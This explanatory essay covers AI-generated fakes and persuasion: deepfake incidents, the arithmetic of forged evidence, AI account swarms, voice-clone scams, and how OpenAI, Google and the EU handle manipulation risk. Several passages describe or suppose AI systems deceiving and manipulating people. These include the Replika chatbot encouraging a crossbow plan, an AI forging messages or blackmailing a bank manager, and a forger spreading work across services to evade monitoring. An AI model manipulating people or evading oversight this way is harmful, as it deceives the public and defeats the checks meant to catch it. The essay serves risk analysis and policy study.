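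Telling people that a video is fake doesn't entirely remove its effect. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them that it was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence on judgements of guilt, but many people who believed the warning still relied on the video.

### The Pentagon image and later fakes

On 22 May 2023, an AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread across social media. Verified accounts shared it, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. The local fire department announced that there had been no explosion, and share prices recovered within minutes. CSIS considers the lasting harm small, but suggests that the panic might have gone further in a country where fewer people trusted official denials.

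The fake moved prices without needing to persuade many people. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that an attack on Washington has begun may sell shares at once, because waiting for confirmation could be expensive. Automated trading can react even faster.

Political fakes have mostly been harder to evaluate. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. His party came second, with 18% of the vote to the winner's 23%. As with the Zinoviev letter, the timing was suspicious, the fake was widely known, and other explanations for the result were easy to find. CSIS reports that in Turkey the same year, a presidential candidate withdrew after an alleged AI-generated sex tape spread. If the tape caused his withdrawal, it did so by changing one man's decision.

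During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. Many of the fakes exaggerated Iran's military success. View counts are weak evidence of persuasion, since many viewers will have doubted a clip, scrolled past it or already supported the side it favoured. In January 2026, AI-generated photographs of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro under arrest spread within hours of his capture by American forces. People who believed the photographs were real were still right that he had been captured.

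Older methods of deception still compete with AI. CSIS found that AI had made less difference to the spread of false political stories than to fraud, because real footage with a false caption still works and costs almost nothing. A written lie about a real event can also be enough. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and social media posts falsely named the attacker as an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. The posts directed people's anger about the murders at Muslims and migrants. A riot broke out near a mosque in the town the next evening, and riots followed in other towns.

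### The arithmetic of fakery

Suppose a foreign observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a government is secretly killing prisoners. If the government is doing this, there is a 20% chance that footage of a killing will appear this year. If it isn't, the chance is 1%, because someone might misidentify footage from another country. The likelihood ratio is 20, so footage would raise the observer's belief from 5% to about 51%.

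Now suppose forgers start producing convincing fakes, with a probability of 0.09 if the government is innocent. Footage then appears with a probability of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 even though no killings have taken place, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.2/0.10, or 2. The observer's belief should rise to only about 10%. (If forgers were just as active when the government was guilty, the ratio would be about 2.7 and the belief would rise to 13%.)

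The calculation is the same for a genuine recording, because the observer can't tell it from a fake. If a prisoner risks their life to film a murder, the recording now raises the observer's probability that the murder happened from 5% to 10%, when it used to raise it to 51%. The observer would need five independent recordings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to be moved further than one recording used to move them.

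An observer who doesn't know about the forgers will use the old ratio of 20, so a fake will raise their belief to 51%. Fakes are therefore most persuasive while they are rare or use a new method. Once people know how common fakes are, forgers can't raise average belief. In the example, footage appears about one time in ten and raises the observer's belief to 9.5%. When none appears, belief falls to about 4.5%, so the average stays at 5%. A government that really is killing prisoners still benefits, because the evidence against it is now much less convincing.

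The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians won back some support by dismissing a written report as misinformation, but this did not work when there was a video. They collected most of the data before convincing video generators were widely available, so dismissing a video may work better now.

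There are signs of the same problem outside experiments. CSIS notes that both sides in the Israel-Hamas war have often dismissed real footage as fake, and that Russia's use of synthetic media has made Ukrainians more sceptical of everything they see online. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found that a political deepfake more often left British viewers unsure than deceived, and that those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

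The dividend existed before AI. During the First World War, Britain and France spread false stories about German soldiers bayoneting Belgian babies. Human Rights Watch says these stories contributed to scepticism about early reports of the Nazi death camps. It also argues that the incubator story drew attention away from Iraq's real crimes in Kuwait, including hundreds of killings.

Fact-checkers can restore much of the value that evidence has lost. If they expose nine out of ten fakes before people form an opinion, the probability of an unexposed fake falls from 0.09 to 0.009. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to about 10.5, and genuine footage again raises the observer's belief to about 36%. This depends on people trusting the fact-checkers and on the fact-checkers finishing in time.

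### Manufactured witnesses

A clip of an explosion is easier to dismiss on its own than with fifty comments underneath from people who say they heard the blast. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn that AI could supply those commenters. They define a *swarm* as a large group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate with each other, and adjust to how real users respond. Earlier networks of automated accounts mostly posted copies of the same message, which made them fairly easy to find.

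As in the example of the chemical plant, weak evidence becomes much more convincing when it seems to come from many independent sources, and a swarm tries to make one story look like ten separate reports. It could also work over months, without any surprising event, by making an unusual opinion look common. Software can produce a new fake witness for a fraction of a cent, while Hill & Knowlton needed doctors who were willing to testify.

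So far, covert influence operations have used AI mainly to produce more material, with little improvement in quality. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed campaigns linked to Russia, China and other sponsors, and found bad grammar, stiff synthetic newsreaders and websites where the operators had accidentally published their AI prompts. One Russian operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts got very little engagement. A leak suggested that the Chinese company GoLaxy was trying to build something much more sophisticated, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in action.

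Large totals can be misleading here as well. Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels, got 120 million views, but it had posted at least 4,500 videos, so the average was at most about 27,000 views per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of real engagement.

Researchers can only study the operations they detect, and clumsy ones are the easiest to detect. So the absence of known swarms is weaker evidence that none exist than it looks, particularly now that AI agents can run accounts for weeks without supervision. But a swarm's accounts start with no followers, and as with a campaign's chatbot, nobody has a reason to listen to them.

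Fake accounts can also bring about real events. In May 2016, Russian operators with two Facebook pages, one for Texan nationalists and one for Muslims, advertised opposing rallies at the same time and place outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up on both sides and shouted at each other across the street. The rallies were small and passed without serious violence. The advertisements cost about $200, and the operators never had to leave Russia. An AI system could organise similar rallies, since it would only need to write posts and answer messages. Many of the usual checks would not expose the deception, because the rally, the witnesses and the anger would all be genuine.

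### Deceptions aimed at one person

Most of a forger's difficulties are smaller when the audience is one person. Other people don't see the fake, so they can't correct it. In 2024, CSIS put the cost of 30 minutes of synthetic audio in a chosen person's voice at under $10. In experiments by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

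In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate committee that she had answered a call and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a ransom of $1 million. People around DeStefano helped her check, and within minutes she found out that her daughter was safe. Companies have lost money to similar deceptions. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the firm's finance chief, were deepfakes.

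A staged event is much more convincing to a victim who doesn't expect a fake. Suppose the chance that a daughter is in serious trouble on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that if she is, there is a 50% chance that her mother gets a tearful phone call in her voice. If such a call comes on only one day in a million when she is not in trouble, the likelihood ratio is 500,000, and her mother should be about 83% sure that the emergency is real. If criminals fake such calls to one family in 10,000 each day, the ratio falls to about 5,000, and her mother should be only about 5% sure.

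But a parent who thinks there is a 5% chance that their child is in danger may still pay. The caller needs the parent to act within a few minutes, which doesn't require firm belief or a change of outlook. For this purpose, the strongest part of the staging claim is right. A shock and a demand to act immediately can get a parent to send money to a stranger when hours of argument would not.

Changing someone's politics with faked evidence would be much harder. A forged message might convince a woman that her party's local leader had insulted her, and she might leave the party. But she will meet other members, ask what happened and probably find out that the message was forged. A deceiver who wanted to keep her away for years would have to keep inventing evidence, and each new fake could expose the deception.

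### What forgers still can't control

An AI system can generate a photograph of a hole in the Pentagon and a hundred people who claim to have seen it, but not the debris, casualties and damaged walls that a real explosion leaves. The thousands of people who work there, or a reporter who visits, could see that the building has no hole. In Kuwait, the decisive evidence was a cemetery's burial register and the memories of its workers, and generating more testimony would not have changed either.

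This gives fakes an advantage in places that independent witnesses can't reach, such as a prison, a besieged city or a private meeting. Iraq refused to admit investigators to Kuwait, which kept a false story about Iraq from being exposed for months. Forgers can also choose a moment when checking takes too long, such as the last days before a vote. A fake recording of a private conversation has both advantages, which may be why fake audio caused such concern in Slovakia.

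A quick correction is not always enough. The Pentagon image lost its effect within minutes because traders lose money if they act on false news, so they had a strong reason to believe the fire department. In Southport, the police announced on the day of the attack that the suspect was born in Cardiff, but the crowd still gathered outside the mosque the following evening.

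## Forecasts of AI persuasion and how safety policies treat it

Most warnings about AI persuasion concern systems that people talk with, rather than faked events such as explosions. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which might lead to some very strange outcomes. He didn't define superhuman persuasion, and people who disagree about how dangerous it is often mean different things by the term.

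### Why some people expect serious danger

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, described the worry in detail in 2021. She accepted that existing propaganda is weaker than many people think, and that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. But friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do, and AI could act as a friend to every voter, which no campaign could hire enough people to do. Barnes imagined an assistant that answers well whenever its user can check the answer, so the user comes to trust it on questions they can't check and eventually lets it choose their news.

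Political and religious movements already compete for members, and the ones that recruit hardest and keep their members tend to grow. Barnes feared that persuasive AI would strengthen this effect and make the truth of a movement's beliefs matter less. In the worst case, society might split into groups that can't cooperate, or a dictatorship might become permanent. She thought this danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

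In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) worry about who would control public reasoning if machines became more persuasive than 99% of humans. They argue that people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the machines, or on whatever the machines' training rewards, even if nobody planned it. For example, a company loses customers if its chatbot makes obvious mistakes, but it has less reason to prevent plausible falsehoods that users never notice.

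Others argue that AI would need only a slight advantage over people, because it could talk to millions of them at once. Whether that is right depends on whether success makes further success easier. Suppose two movements each have half the population. Every year 12% of the second movement's supporters switch to the first, and 10% of the first's switch to the second. The first movement's share will level off at 12/(12 + 10), or about 55%. But if supporters do the recruiting, a larger movement also has more recruiters, and

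odds of belonging to the first movement = starting odds × e^((a − b)t),

where a and b are the two recruitment rates and t is the time in years. With rates of 0.12 and 0.10, the first movement would have 67% of the population after 35 years, 80% after 70, and eventually almost everyone. A chatbot that a company runs centrally is closer to the first case, unless the people it persuades go on to persuade others.

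### Reasons to expect limits

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. If believing others had usually harmed listeners, evolution would have made them stop listening. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for good reasons, and keep track of who has been reliable. Mercier thinks they err more often by rejecting true claims than by accepting false ones, and that they seldom act on the wild rumours they do accept. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters they believed that a Washington pizzeria was involved in a child abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to investigate, but hardly any of the others did more than send abuse or leave a bad review.

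Mercier expects good arguments to change minds, so his theory doesn't imply the ceiling claim. It does imply that it should be hard for AI to persuade people of things that are false or bad for them. The trial with debaters counts against this, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones and listeners rarely noticed the false ones. People's defences may also work less well against AI, because they evolved to deal with other humans, who can't produce dozens of plausible claims in a few minutes.

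The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that generative AI would do little for influence operations, because false stories were already cheap to produce and the hard part was getting people to see and believe them. The record of such operations so far mostly supports their argument. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that AI might not improve on the best human messages, and that messages from opposing sides might cancel out.

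AI has since been more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, which weakens the first of these points. The second holds only where both sides can reach the public. A government could use AI both to write propaganda and to find and delete the replies, so one censor could do work that used to take hundreds.

### What "superpersuasion" means

AI has probably already passed Burtell and Woodside's threshold in short text conversations with strangers. No champion debater was clearly more persuasive than the AI in that setting, so few other people would be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a much higher threshold for its "critical" level of persuasion, the ability to convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. Current AI is nowhere near that level, since more than half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after the AI had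 argued for it. Altman's forecast has therefore probably come true in short text conversations if judged by Burtell and Woodside's threshold, but it has not come true by OpenAI's.

People also disagree about which methods count as persuasion. Suppose someone asks whether an AI could get a bank manager to open the vault for a stranger. A sceptic imagines the AI chatting with her until she agrees, which seems far-fetched. A believer may imagine an AI that forges a message from her boss, offers her money, threatens to reveal an affair, or has been her closest confidant for two years. They can both be right, because an AI that couldn't get her to open the vault just by chatting with her might still succeed by one of these other methods.

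Believers in the narrower kind of superpersuasion point out that some salespeople and cult leaders have extraordinary influence over certain people. They argue that an AI that could imitate all of them, and pick the right one for each listener, might persuade almost anybody. But these leaders mostly succeed with people who choose to stay. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that about nine in ten people who attended a Unification Church recruitment workshop in Britain didn't join.

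Threats can change behaviour without changing beliefs. During the Korean War, the Chinese controlled what American prisoners ate, read and heard, sometimes for years. Many prisoners signed petitions or recorded broadcasts for their captors, but only 21 of the more than 4,000 survivors refused to go home.

### Persuading a few powerful people

Average shifts in opinion matter less if one person can make the decision. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days of hearing it. The letter was a written argument about an event that hadn't happened, though its effect also depended on Einstein's name and on a banker who knew the president and delivered it in person. The committee got only $6,000 for its first experiments, and the full project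 didn't begin until more evidence arrived two years later.

This route is easier if any one of many people would suffice than if the AI needs particular people. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of winning over any one official. If it can try 50 officials and needs only one of them, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If it needs three particular officials, its chance is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but an official who recognizes an attempt may warn the others.

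Nobody has run a persuasion trial on ministers or chief executives. The closest evidence is Coppock's experiment on the flat tax, in which policy professionals were harder to persuade than the public. Burtell and Woodside describe the more striking case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and he went public after the company dismissed his claims and put him on leave. Google hadn't designed LaMDA to convince him of anything. One case doesn't show how common this is, but Lemoine worked inside the company that built the system, where a persuaded person could do the most to help it.

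### Prompting people who already agree

Suppose 10 million people in a country already sympathise with a cause and 1 in 1,000 of them would join a protest. If AI raised that share to 3 in 1,000, the crowd would grow from 10,000 to 30,000 without anyone's opinion changing. The petition trials show that AI can have a similar effect on very small actions.

The only evidence on whether AI persuades people to take dangerous actions comes from individual cases. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which encouraged him when he described his plan. But he had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family before he started using the app, and he was psychotic at the time. The chatbot may have strengthened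 his resolve, or he may have gone to the castle without its encouragement.

### Gaining trust over months

Xiaoice, a companion chatbot from Microsoft's Asian division, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, according to Burtell and Woodside. Its designers optimised it for long conversations, and an in-house study found that its conversations averaged 23 exchanges per session, compared with nine when people texted each other. Burtell and Woodside imagine a chatbot like this asking its user about a televised election debate and then casting doubt on one of the candidates.

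People do become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Nobody has shown, however, that those users would also have adopted political views from the model.

Kalla's eight-week experiment used a general assistant, not a companion, so it doesn't settle the question. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and MIT assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks, but they measured loneliness and emotional dependence, not changes of opinion. A trial of this route would have to give people a companion for months, vary the opinions it expresses, and then measure the users' own opinions. This would be ethically awkward, because it would mean deceiving people about something they had come to regard as a friend.

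### Persuasion and manipulation

Policies can't reasonably forbid AI to change people's minds, since good tutors and doctors do that too, so they need a way to separate acceptable influence from the rest. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by how the influence works. *Rational persuasion* gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that make people's decisions less their own. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs. The paper treats coercion, such as a threat of violence, as a separate form of influence and doesn't cover it.

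On this view, whether a method of persuasion is wrong does not depend on whether its result is good. As an example of a harmless method with a bad result, El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded, for good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Measuring only how far opinions moved would not distinguish a doctor's honest advice from a fraudster's lies.

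They admit that the distinction is hard to apply. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and also shame a client about their weight. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts, which may mislead people without any false statements. In the *Levers* experiments, telling the models to use facts seemed like asking them to persuade rationally, but it made them less accurate.

A check on arguments can completely miss manipulation through staged events. If someone forges a video of a massacre, an honest commentator can reason correctly from it to a false conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues would count the forgery as misrepresentation, but a reader who examined only the commentator's text would find nothing wrong, because the manipulation is in the evidence.

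### OpenAI's changing policy

OpenAI's 2023 framework treated persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as pathogens, and AI that acts autonomously. A model as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece counted as medium risk. One that matched a "country-wide change agent" counted as high risk, and OpenAI could not release it unless safeguards lowered the risk. The persuasion category also included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access).

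In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks don't meet these criteria, but did not say which ones they fail.

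A slow shift in public opinion would probably fail OpenAI's last criterion. A staged event that started a war could be both severe and immediate, but it would less clearly be new, since German agents staged a similar incident at Gleiwitz without AI, using a radio broadcast and a murdered farmer. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible for a different kind of attacker or at a much lower cost. A faked pretext might qualify that way, though it would still be hard to measure in advance.

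In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts had mixed reactions to the framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

In May 2026, persuasion returned to OpenAI's safety policies as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet new laws in California and the EU. The company has set risk tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.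 In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after a model came close to its critical threshold for hacking.

### Google and the European Union

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. In the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change has to happen over the course of interactions with the model and be likely to add to harm on a severe scale.

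Google also labels this threshold exploratory. It recommends moderately strong security to prevent theft of such a model, and argues against costlier measures because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. OpenAI's definition refers to behaviour and to campaigns aimed at public opinion, but does not mention decision-makers.

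### What conversation tests would miss

Google has published the most detailed account of how a company tests for manipulation, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). It describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed investments, health or public policy with an AI, and in some groups the AI had explicit instructions to manipulate them. The researchers measured how much people's views and choices changed, and how often the AI used manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that some decisions had real stakes, so the results don't depend only on what people said they believed.

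The AI was least effective on health. Its success on one subject did not predict its success on another, so a reassuring result about dietary supplements is no evidence about elections. King notes that the studies took place in a controlled setting, and says the company will next examine audio, video, images and AI agents that can take actions.

If the staging claim is right, those planned studies matter more than the completed ones, because the victims of a staged event may never talk to the AI. Someone could use a model to forge a recording, run fifty fake witnesses and email three newsrooms, and the public would see only the resulting news story. Google's threshold would not cover this, because it applies only when people change over the course of interactions with the model. Counting manipulative tactics in chat transcripts would not detect it either. Google's main reason for avoiding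 costly security, that the harm develops slowly, would also not hold, since a false story about an attack can start a riot by the next evening.

A better test would measure how long a fake survives. Researchers could give an AI agent a simulated news environment and have it try to make an invented incident look real, while professional fact-checkers try to expose it. They would count how many people acted on the story before the correction reached them, instead of how many still believed it a month later. OpenAI already plans research on related abilities, since its 2025 framework has a category for AI that carries out long plans without human direction, including social engineering.

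Monitoring after release guards against faked events better than a conversation test does, because a company can notice an account writing fifty eyewitness reports of the same explosion. But OpenAI can't monitor models that people run on their own computers, and a careful forger could spread the work across several companies' services.

OpenAI also supports C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a photograph or video. Its effect depends on who can use it. In the earlier example of footage from a prison, widespread forgery cut the likelihood ratio of a recording from 20 to 2. Suppose half of all honest footage now carries a valid signature, and forgers can obtain one for 1% of their fakes. Signed footage then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.0059, or about 17, which raises the observer's belief from 5% to 47%. Unsigned footage has a ratio of 0.1/0.0941, or about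 1.06, and barely changes the belief. If a prisoner's old phone can't sign footage, the recording would therefore be less convincing than before signatures were introduced. Signatures also wouldn't prevent deception about who caused a real event, such as a riot that someone secretly provoked.
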